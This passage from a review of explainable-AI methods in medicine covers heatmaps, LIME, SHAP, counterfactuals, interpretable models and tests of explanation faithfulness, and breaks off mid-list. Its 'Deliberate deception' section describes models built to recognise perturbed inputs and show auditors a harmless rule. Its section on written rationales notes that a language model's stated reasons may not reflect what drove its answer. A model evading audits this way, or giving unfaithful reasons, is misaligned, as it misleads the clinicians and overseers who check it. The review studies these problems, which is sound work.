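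The baseline must be chosen more carefully for a radiograph than for a photograph. The formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however much it affects the output. Caries appears as a dark area on a bitewing, so a black baseline will understate the importance of the pixels a dentist looks for. A developer can choose a grey or blurred baseline, but the attributions then explain the difference from that baseline rather than from a black one.

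Even with a good baseline, readers can learn little from the numbers about how pixels jointly affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network applies to them.

### Occlusion and attention

Occlusion is the easiest image method to understand. The software covers one patch of the image, usually with grey, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. It repeats this patch by patch across the whole image. The patches that lower the score most when covered appear brightest on the heatmap.

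Occlusion requires the model to run once for each position of the patch. If a patch of 32 by 32 pixels moves across a 224 by 224 pixel image in steps of 8 pixels, it occupies 25 × 25 = 625 positions, so the model has to run 625 times. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps for their image of a cat and a dog with a small fraction of the computation.

Unlike a gradient, occlusion measures what the model does when part of the image is missing. But a tooth with a grey square on it is unlike any image in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that altering pixels may lower the score simply because the network wasn't trained on anything similar. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If the enamel on both sides of a contact looks decayed, covering one side may leave the score unchanged because the other is still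 visible. On the disputed bitewing, a patch large enough to cover the dark spot would also cover the overlap, so occlusion can't separate their effects either.

Some newer networks, called transformers, calculate attention weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage of processing. Developers can display these weights as a heatmap with almost no extra computation. But information also passes through the network by other routes, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that looking at attention alone gives an incomplete picture.

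### Prototypes and similar cases

Clinicians often justify a diagnosis by comparing the patient with earlier ones, and software can make similar comparisons. In the simplest version, the system searches a library of past cases and displays those whose internal values in the network are closest to those of the current image. A dentist could then see the five earlier tooth surfaces that are most similar by this measure, along with what the treating dentists found. This explanation is post hoc because the model makes its prediction without looking up those cases.

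A prototype network makes its prediction by comparing an image with parts of its training images. Rudin describes one that Chen, Li and colleagues developed to recognise birds. During training, the network selects small parts of images as prototypes for each species, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely each part of a new photograph resembles the prototypes, adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. The network displays the prototypes and similarities it used in this sum, so they are a faithful account of its last step.

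The earlier steps remain hard to follow. The network learned its measure of similarity from data, so a dentist might see that a patch of enamel matches a prototypical lesion without knowing whether they match in shape, darkness or texture. The clinicians Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed had a similar reservation about examples.

### LIME

Risk scores have no image to highlight, so their explanations usually assign a number to each item of patient data. The same example illustrates the next few methods. A model estimates a hospital patient's risk of death from age and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The table shows the model's estimate with both inputs, with only one and with neither.

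| | Age unknown | Age known |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate unknown | 10% | 15% |
| Lactate known | 25% | 40% |

Most models can't run with a missing value, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting estimates. The 10% is the average risk across all patients, and the 40% is the estimate for this patient.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single patient. It creates many altered versions of the patient's data, runs the complex model on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the real patient. It then looks for the weighted sum of a few inputs that best reproduces the complex model's outputs. In symbols, it chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

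Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *f* is the complex model, *z* is an altered version of the patient and π(*z*) is its weight. The weight shrinks as *z* becomes less like the patient, and the user decides how quickly. The user also limits how many inputs *g* may contain, so that the list stays short enough to read. In the example that Ribeiro and colleagues give, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

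The mortality example has only four versions of the patient. If the version with both inputs has a weight of 1, the versions with one input 0.5 each and the version with neither 0.25, the best fit gives lactate 21.7 points and age 11.7. If all four versions count equally, lactate gets 20 points and age 10. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that the clinician never sees. The fit is also inexact. The complex model predicted 40% for this patient, while the simple model predicts 38.9% with the first set of weights and 37.5% with the second.

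Real models have too many inputs for LIME to test every altered version of the patient's data, so it draws a random sample. Two runs on the same patient can therefore produce different lists of influential inputs. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, a review of models for bone disease, describes this instability as one of LIME's main limitations.

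LIME also explains decisions about images by dividing the picture into patches of similar pixels, greying out random combinations of them and fitting the weighted sum to the results. In 2016 this took about ten minutes per image for one large network, whereas explaining a prediction from a risk model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can't explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling brown-tinted photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture and no selection of patches can account for it. They also note that a weighted sum may fit badly if the model is strongly curved even close to the patient, and suggest showing users how well it fits.

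### Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP also gives each input a number, but it uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. An input's contribution depends on which inputs the model already has. In the example, lactate adds 15 points if it is added first and 25 if the model already has the age. The Shapley value is the input's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

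| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 25 − 10 = 15 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| Age first | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 10 |

Lactate gets 20 points and age gets 10. Together they account for the whole rise of 30 points, from the baseline risk of 10% to the patient's 40%. With *n* inputs, the general formula for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

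The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average output given only those inputs. Adding all the values to the baseline always gives the prediction (*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, 2025). LIME does not guarantee this, and in the first calculation above its two numbers added up to 33.3 instead of 30.

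*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, argues for the method on the basis of a theorem. It names three properties that an explanation of this additive kind should have:

- The values add up to the prediction.
- A missing input gets a value of zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, that input's value does not fall.

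Only Shapley values have all three properties. This theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other methods that divide a prediction into a sum, but it does not establish that clinicians need an explanation in that form.

A sum loses information when inputs interact. In the example, lactate and age together raise the risk by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra amount equally between them. A second model that always adds 20 points for lactate and 10 for age, with no interaction, would give this patient the same SHAP values. But if the physician knew the patient's age and was waiting for the lactate result, that result would add 25 points in the first model and 20 in the second.

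Methods with equally sound mathematics can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of its two inputs. One input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that reaches 1, since it determines the output throughout. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both have changed. Both sets of numbers add up to the change in the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

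The number of sets doubles with each added input. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes an intensive care study that used 28 clinical features, which form about 268 million sets. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses the structure of one kind of model to calculate them. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapted SHAP to models made of many decision trees, which are common in risk prediction.

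How the software fills in unknown inputs also matters, especially in medicine, where many measurements are correlated. If it draws age and kidney function from other patients' data independently of each other, it can create a 90-year-old with the kidneys of a 20-year-old, and the model's estimate for such a patient may mean little. If it preserves the correlation between the two, an input the model hardly uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use.

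SHAP values are local, but developers often average their absolute size over many patients to produce a global explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pancreatic cancer prediction* describes using this average to rank predictors by their overall importance to the model. In the intensive care study of patients with *E. coli* infections, the top five of the 28 features were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium.

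### What the numbers do not say about disease

The 20 points for lactate are its contribution to the model's prediction. They don't show that lactate causes 20 percentage points of this patient's risk, or that a treatment that lowers lactate would reduce the risk by that amount. Lactate rises in severe illness for several reasons, so a model can use it as a sign of severity even if lactate itself does no harm. Sedative use is a clearer example, because physicians tend to sedate patients who are already sick enough to need a ventilator. A high SHAP value for sedatives is therefore not evidence that they cause deaths. The same reasoning applies to a pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective, which was not evidence that asthma protects patients.

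*Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* reviews cancer models that combine several kinds of molecular data. It describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical and oncology literature, but warns against treating its popularity as evidence of causal validity. The warning applies equally to LIME and heatmaps, since all these methods measure how a model's output depends on its input, not cause and effect in the patient. Establishing a cause requires a trial or a careful causal analysis of observational data.

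### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Rudin's example is a refused loan that the bank would have granted if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. In the mortality example, suppose the hospital's alert goes off at a risk of 30%. The software could search altered versions of the patient's data for the one closest to the original with a risk below 30%, and report that the alert would not have gone off if lactate had been 2.5 instead of 4 mmol/L.

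A reader can follow a counterfactual explanation without knowing about baselines or averages. But to find the closest counterfactual, the developer has to decide how large a change in, say, lactate equals a given change in blood pressure, and a different decision can yield a different explanation. A patient can also have several counterfactuals that are almost equally close. Developers usually forbid impossible changes, such as making the patient younger, but a possible change may still be useless as advice. For example, a lower lactate would have prevented the alert, but the patient might be just as ill.

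Rudin objects that counterfactuals do not help a professional add information that the model lacks. For example, a physician may know that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, which can briefly raise lactate. The counterfactual shows what change would stop the alert, but it does not help the physician work out how much the seizure should lower the estimated risk.

### Interpretable models

All the methods so far, except the prototype network, try to explain a model that nobody can read. The alternative is an interpretable model, such as a points score. Physicians built most of medicine's hundreds of points scores by hand, but computers can now derive them from data. Rudin describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM, which chooses whole-number points between −10 and 10 for each predictor. It minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for every predictor it includes, so it includes a predictor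 only if that reduces the error by more than the penalty. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to balance these demands by hand for a screening questionnaire on attention deficit disorder in adults, and the algorithm helped him finish it.

A points score treats everyone over a cut-off alike. A generalised additive model is more flexible, because it replaces the points for each predictor with a curve:

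log-odds of death = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(lactate) + …

The model adds up each variable's contribution to the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. A clinician can see from the lactate curve exactly how much each value contributes. However, a purely additive model can't represent interactions on this scale. In the example, lactate on its own triples the odds (from 10% to 25% risk) and age multiplies them by about 1.6 (from 10% to 15% risk). An additive model would combine these into a risk of about 35% for this patient, whereas the complex model gives 40%. If the difference isn't noise, the developer can add a term for the pair, which a clinician can still read as a two-way chart.

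Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Even when the two agree, the explanation may reach the prediction in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations.

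She also sees practical dangers. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A short score is easier to fill in correctly and to check. A physician can also see what it leaves out, for instance that a recent seizure played no part in the result.

Rudin rejects the common belief that complex models are more accurate on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as age and laboratory results. On data from Florida, a model with three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, interpretable models did as well as black boxes. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a larger group of such models is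 more likely to include a simple one.

Images are the hardest case for her position, as she partly concedes. Deep learning has brought large gains in image analysis, and a short list of important pixels would mean nothing to a radiologist because a single pixel has no meaning on its own. She proposes prototype networks, which she reports were about as accurate as the networks they came from. However, they are harder to train, and she illustrates them with a picture of a sparrow rather than a radiograph. For a caries detector, the practical choice is still mostly between a post hoc explanation and no explanation.

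Later work has not settled how much accuracy interpretable models give up in medicine. Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, write that interpretable models may sacrifice performance in complex clinical settings, but their review of 36 studies did not pool accuracy figures because the tasks and data differed too much. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found that only three of 82 user studies explicitly compared models on both performance and explainability. Rudin's examples come mostly from criminal justice and credit. For a risk score, the sensible course is to test an interpretable model on the same patients as the black box. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report the interpretable model's accuracy, so that a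 hospital could judge whether any extra accuracy is worth the loss of a readable calculation.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, share many of Rudin's objections to post hoc explanations and argue that experts should put more effort into verifying outputs. They accept that these explanation tools can help find faults in a model.

### Written rationales

Afroogh and colleagues call a language model's written reasons a self-explanation, because the model produces the justification for its own output. These reasons do not necessarily reveal the computation behind a diagnosis, because the model generates them the same way it generates the diagnosis, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates probabilities for the possible next tokens from all the text so far, selects a token and adds it to the text.

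When a physician asks a language model for a diagnosis and then for an explanation, the model generates words that are likely to follow the case description and the diagnosis it has already given. It has learned from many human-written texts what good clinical reasons look like, so it will probably mention findings such as a fever and a raised white cell count. No step in this process identifies which details actually led to the diagnosis. If someone replaced the diagnosis with a different one, the model could well produce fluent reasons for that one.

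If the model is asked for its reasoning first, the reasons become part of the text from which it calculates its answer, so they can influence it. For a problem with several stages, such as adjusting a drug dose for weight and then for kidney function, the model may need to write down the intermediate result to get the final one right. But it still has the whole case description available when it writes the answer, so a detail that never appears in the reasoning, such as the patient's sex or a colleague's suggested diagnosis in the notes, can affect the answer directly. The model may also be likely to give a particular answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may then lead up to that answer. A reader can't tell from the text which of these happened.

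For images, a separate model sometimes generates the written explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes a captioning model that generates summaries of chest X-rays. If one network detects caries and another generates the sentence "a dark area in the enamel of the outer surface", that sentence describes the radiograph or the first network's output. It may be accurate and useful to the dentist, like the written reports that physicians rated highly in Wagner and Schlippe's survey. But it doesn't show what the detector responded to, because it would read the same if the detector had responded to the overlap between the teeth.

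Researchers can test a model's rationale, for example by altering a detail it cites and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also study the network's internal components, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Afroogh and colleagues note that the resulting explanation may itself be complex, so it is more useful to researchers than to a clinician with little time.

### Which methods medical studies use

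SHAP and Grad-CAM are the most common explanation methods, and the choice between them depends largely on the type of data. Of the 36 studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME, with some studies using more than one. Imaging studies mostly used Grad-CAM, while studies of diagnosis and rehabilitation from patient data used SHAP or LIME. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports the same division and adds that attention was the most common choice for clinical text and genetic sequences. In brain imaging, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) counted the methods listed in two earlier surveys, and Grad-CAM and its close variants were the most common in both. Grad-CAM was also the most common method in dental imaging, accounting for 36 of the 76 uses that Al-Hammad and colleagues counted.

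Studies that tested explanations on users used a similar mix of methods. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 17 used SHAP, 12 used a model from an inherently interpretable family, 10 used prototypes or related examples, 7 used Grad-CAM, and 5 used counterfactuals.

Many medical AI studies include no explanation of the AI's decisions. The table gives figures from five reviews, each of a different field: *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (which covers ordinary photographs of the mouth), *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* and *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*.

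| Field | Studies with an explanation method | Most common method |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative care | 61 of 121 (50%) | Ranking of predictors (45 studies) |
| Oral cancer photographs | 47 of 127 (37%) | Grad-CAM (31) |
| Lifestyle data | 22 of 65 (34%) | SHAP (21) |
| Brain tumour MRI | 40 of 213 (19%) | Grad-CAM |
| Chronic kidney disease | 16 of 169 (9%) | SHAP (7, including 2 with LIME) |

The reviews counted studies differently. For example, the palliative care review found another 11 studies that used interpretable models without presenting them as explainable AI, but did not include them in the 61. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to the differences between fields.

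Studies often don't use explanation methods to their full potential. SHAP can explain the estimate for an individual patient, which is what a physician at the bedside would need. But *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed sepsis models and found that the 64 studies with explanations mostly used them to rank predictors across all patients, with age and lactate among those highlighted most often. Such a ranking can reassure a developer that the model uses sensible information, but it doesn't explain the estimate for a particular patient to the physician.

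The popularity of a method is also weak evidence of its quality. According to *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, researchers keep using SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM because they are popular, not because systematic comparison has favoured them. Their popularity is probably helped by the fact that all three have free software and none requires the developer to build a different model. None of the studies in the osteoporosis review measured whether its explanations were faithful to the model or stayed the same after small changes to the input.

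## Laboratory tests of whether explanations match the model

Researchers can test an explanation without a clinician by altering the model or the image and checking whether the explanation changes as it should. They have no correct heatmap to compare against for a real network, so each test checks for one property that a faithful explanation should have. An explanation that passes can still be wrong in ways the test does not cover.

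### Randomising the model

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers it uses to turn an image into a score. If a researcher overwrites the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer tell caries from sound enamel. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't have reflected what the network had learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to several heatmap methods. The researchers took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and randomised its layers in turn, starting nearest the output, until no trained weights were left. They recomputed the heatmaps as they went. The heatmaps from Grad-CAM and simple gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same throughout. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards the negative ones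 on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by Grad-CAM's heatmap to get finer detail.

Both of these methods draw sharp, convincing outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which traces contours without using any model, produces strikingly similar pictures. On a bitewing, methods like these could trace the enamel neatly even if the network had learned nothing about teeth.

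In their second test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a new network on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but could only guess on new ones. If a heatmap for a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned from real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis. Grad-CAM and simple gradients changed in this test as well. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to anyone who did not know about the shuffling.

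Randomising the network's last layers almost immediately changed the values that integrated gradients assigned to pixels. Many switched from positive (counting for the answer) to negative (counting against it). The picture made from these values changed much less, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so outlines from the input image remain in the picture. Software that displays only the size of each value, not its sign, hides most of the change.

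*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has been influential, but its findings about particular methods do not apply to every task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. It used artificial images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good heatmap should highlight only that object. Both simple gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The results can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. On one of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's heatmaps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed the original test.

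### Four tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test and three others to medical images. They used 10,675 chest X-rays from a dataset on pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) and 14,863 from a dataset on pneumonia. For each disease they trained networks to decide whether it was present and computed heatmaps with eight methods. The four tests asked the following:

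- Does the heatmap mark the diseased area better than a fixed map that ignores the image?
- Does it change when the weights are random?
- Does it stay similar when the same kind of network is trained again?
- Does it stay similar in a different kind of network?

The fixed map was the average of all the areas experts had marked in the training and validation images. For the second question, a method passed if randomising the weights changed its heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. For the last two questions, the similarity had to exceed 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical. The table shows the diseases for which each method passed.

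| Method | Marks disease better than the fixed map | Changes with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar in another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |
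| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Simple gradients and two smoothed methods | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |

No method passed all four tests for either disease. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, marked the disease best and stayed stable after retraining. But XRAI and integrated gradients were the only methods that failed the randomisation test for both diseases. A radiologist comparing the eight heatmaps would probably have preferred XRAI's, although they depended too little on what the network had learned. This is possibly because XRAI takes its regions from the image, so its heatmaps tend to follow the anatomy whatever the network's weights are.

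The fixed map was hard to beat because these diseases tend to appear in similar places. Arun and colleagues scored each heatmap by how much of the diseased area it highlighted and how little else, with 1 as a perfect score. For pneumonia, the fixed map scored 0.465, XRAI scored 0.519, and the other seven methods scored lower than the fixed map. For two smoothed methods, an untrained network's heatmaps marked pneumonia better than the trained network's. A heatmap that falls on the right part of the lung is therefore weak evidence that the network used that area.

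Networks trained specifically to locate disease did better than the heatmap methods. One trained to outline pneumothorax scored 0.404, compared with 0.224 for XRAI, the best heatmap method on that dataset. Another, trained to draw boxes around pneumonia, scored 0.596. Arun and colleagues recommend using such networks to show where disease is.

Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on both chest X-ray datasets, after failing it on photographs in 2018. On X-rays of the arm and hand, integrated gradients passed the test and Grad-CAM failed it, the reverse of the chest X-ray results. No method passed all four tests there either. A manufacturer of caries software would have to run the test on its own network with bitewings, because Grad-CAM's good result on photographs isn't evidence that the software's heatmaps are faithful.

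### Repeating the training

Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights because each starts training from different random numbers. If both diagnose equally well, a user might expect them to give similar heatmaps for the same X-ray.

In the pneumothorax data, the similarity between the heatmaps of two such networks ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax produced outlines with a similarity of 0.976. Heatmaps were more similar for pneumonia, where XRAI reached 0.836, higher than the 0.802 for networks trained to draw boxes.

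Unstable heatmaps can still be faithful. Two networks might both diagnose a collapsed lung, one from the lung's edge and the other from the missing lung markings beyond it, and their different heatmaps would both be correct. Arun and colleagues accept that two models need not have the same explanation, but they treat stability as desirable. It matters in practice because manufacturers retrain their software. After an update, a dentist could see a heatmap move from one side of a contact to the other, although the radiograph and the diagnosis had not changed.

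Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either. An edge detector gives identical results after every retraining.

### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

A deletion test checks more directly whether the highlighted pixels influenced the output. The software removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, runs the model again and records the new score. Suppose a caries network gives a tooth surface a score of 0.90. Greying out the top tenth of the pixels lowers the score to 0.30, while greying out a random tenth lowers it to 0.80. The pixels ranked highest by the heatmap therefore affect this network's score much more than randomly chosen pixels do. If both deletions lowered the score to 0.80, the heatmap would be no better than random selection at identifying influential pixels.

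The random comparison is essential because covering any large area in grey may lower the score. As with occlusion, the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Researchers can retrain the network on images with the pixels removed, but then they are testing a different network.

Another test starts from a blurred image and restores the highlighted pixels first. If the heatmap is good, the network should need only a few restored pixels to reach the correct diagnosis. Performance information curves plot this recovery, and *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* applies them to MRI scans of brain tumours and chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19. Blurring preserves the rough shape of the anatomy, so the altered image is less strange than one with grey patches. But if a network can diagnose from the blurred shape alone, the curve is a poor measure of the heatmap's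 quality.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays slightly and measured whether the heatmap changed along with the prediction. They found alterations that left a commercial prototype's heatmaps unaffected but reduced its area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones, by 8.6%. Experts who tried to pick out the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time. A radiologist could therefore see an apparently unaltered image with the usual heatmap even though the prediction had become less reliable. Because Zhang and colleagues chose their alterations for the test, the result doesn't show how often ordinary noise or a different X-ray machine would have the same effect.

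Like occlusion, a deletion test can't show whether the mark on the disputed bitewing depends on the dark spot or the overlapping teeth. A researcher would need to edit out only one of them, for example by lightening the dark spot without changing the tooth contours, and then check whether the mark remains.

### Comparing heatmaps with experts' outlines

Experts can outline a disease on an image, and researchers can then measure how well a heatmap matches the outline. A common measure is intersection over union:

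overlap = area inside both the heatmap and the outline / area inside either one

A perfect match scores 1, but a coarse heatmap can't come close to that for a small lesion, even when it is in the right place. If Grad-CAM colours only the cell containing a 1 mm square enamel lesion, the overlap is about 0.5 when cells are about 1.4 mm wide, as in a crop of one tooth. It falls to about 0.03 when cells are nearly 6 mm wide, as on a whole bitewing. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the outline.

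Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another, so the fairest comparison is with a second group of radiologists. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings and three others drew a second set. In the results, published in 2022, Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate of seven heatmap methods, but its average overlap with the reference across the ten findings was 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes. Its overlap was 76% lower for lung lesions, but higher than the second group's for consolidation and atelectasis (fluid-filled and collapsed lung tissue). Enamel caries is small and irregular, so it belongs among the harder cases.

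The same X-rays show that overlap depends little on accuracy. The network recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very accurately, with an area under the curve of 0.97, but the heatmap's strongest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the network used something outside the outline to recognise devices, or the heatmap misrepresented what it used. The overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations.

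More recent work on three-dimensional scans found worse results. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports one radiologist's ratings of 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps, 50 from each of three datasets, all produced with one standard 3D network design. The radiologist judged that 37 heatmaps marked the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core.

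Van Nistelrooij, Jurkáček and colleagues (*Development and Validation of AI System for Tooth Detection and Diagnosis*, 2026) trained networks to recognise ten findings on images of single teeth cropped from larger radiographs. Three dentists outlined four of these findings: fillings, root canal treatments, caries and lesions at the tip of the root. The researchers laid Grad-CAM heatmaps over the outlines and concluded from example images that the models had used the same areas as the dentists.

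The overlap supports the weaker conclusion that the heatmaps look right to a dentist. The crops were already centred on one tooth, and the researchers limited each displayed heatmap to the box around that tooth, so the colour could not fall on a neighbouring tooth or on a marker at the edge of the film. They also didn't report heatmaps from an untrained network for comparison. On chest X-rays, heatmaps from untrained networks sometimes marked pneumonia better than those from trained networks. As on the disputed bitewing, a heatmap in the right place could also reflect the overlap between two teeth rather than the caries.

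About 31% of the teeth in which this system reported caries had none, according to the reference diagnoses. A dentist would want to know whether the heatmap looks different on those teeth, but measuring overlap with real lesions doesn't show this. Van Nistelrooij and colleagues write that the heatmaps show general locations and are too imprecise for a deeper understanding of the model's decisions. Evaluations of this kind are common. Of the 61 dental imaging studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed, 27 assessed their explanations only qualitatively.

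A faithful heatmap can also overlap poorly with the experts' outlines. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which physicians insert to drain a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). If a network detects the tube instead of the pneumothorax, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tube, most of which may lie outside the outline, and get a low score. A researcher who chooses the explanation method with the highest overlap could therefore reject the one that would have revealed this shortcut.

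### When LIME and SHAP disagree

When an explanation consists of numbers, experts cannot draw an outline to check it against, so researchers often compare methods with each other instead. LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently even when both work as intended.

In a simple hypothetical model, predicted risk rises by 4 percentage points for every extra mmol/L of lactate and by 0.5 points for every year of age. A patient is 85 and has a lactate of 2.5 mmol/L, while the hospital averages are 65 years and 2 mmol/L. SHAP measures how far each of the patient's values moves the prediction from the average. Age contributes 20 × 0.5 = 10 points and lactate contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, so age ranks first.

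LIME can be set to vary the measurements themselves and report how much a typical change in each one changes the model's estimate. If patients typically differ by 12 years in age and by 2.5 mmol/L in lactate, age gets 12 × 0.5 = 6 points and lactate gets 2.5 × 4 = 10 points, so lactate ranks first. Both lists are correct, but SHAP's shows what makes this patient's estimate unusual, while LIME's shows which measurements would change the estimate most if they varied by a typical amount. A physician who sees only a ranked list labelled "most important factors" can't tell which of these it shows.

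With more complex models, the methods also differ because of random sampling and the way they fill in missing values. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. One of their measures is the proportion of top-ranked inputs that two methods share. If LIME lists lactate, age and potassium and SHAP lists age, sedation and lactate, they share two of their top three. Another measure is whether the methods agree that an input raises or lowers the prediction. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagreed and that the data scientists who used them had no principled way to choose between them.

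Agreement between two methods would not prove that they are faithful to the model, since both can share the same flaw. When methods disagree, developers can also look at the results and then choose the list that clinicians will find most plausible.

### Deliberate deception

LIME and SHAP run a model on altered, unrealistic versions of patient data. A developer can add a component that recognises these versions, so that the model applies one rule to real patients and a harmless rule to the altered data. The explanation then describes the harmless rule.

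In 2020, Slack and colleagues used data on criminal justice and credit to show that models can be built to produce misleading LIME and SHAP explanations. Their models decided real cases by race or sex, while the explanations pointed to irrelevant factors. The technique worked somewhat less well against SHAP than against LIME.

A hospital is unlikely to buy software built to deceive it in this way. But a model can also behave differently on unrealistic data by accident, because it learned nothing about such patients, and then the explanation describes behaviour that no real patient would encounter. To find out whether a risk score disadvantages women, a hospital should compare the score's errors in real women and men rather than rely on a list of SHAP values in which sex ranks low.

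### An impossibility result

Some limits apply even when the developer is honest and the software computes every value exactly. For example, a model might have blood potassium as its only input. Both low and high potassium are dangerous, so risk may fall and then rise as the level increases. If the average predicted risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%, SHAP must assign the whole difference, +5 percentage points, to potassium.

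Two models can both give these figures, and the same SHAP value of +5, even though the patient's level lies on a rising part of the curve in one and a falling part in the other. Slightly more potassium would raise the predicted risk in the first model and lower it in the second. A physician might read "+5" as a sign that the patient's potassium is too high, but the number doesn't show whether the model would predict a lower risk if the level were lower.

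Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. Their theorem concerns methods with two properties:

1. The values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline.
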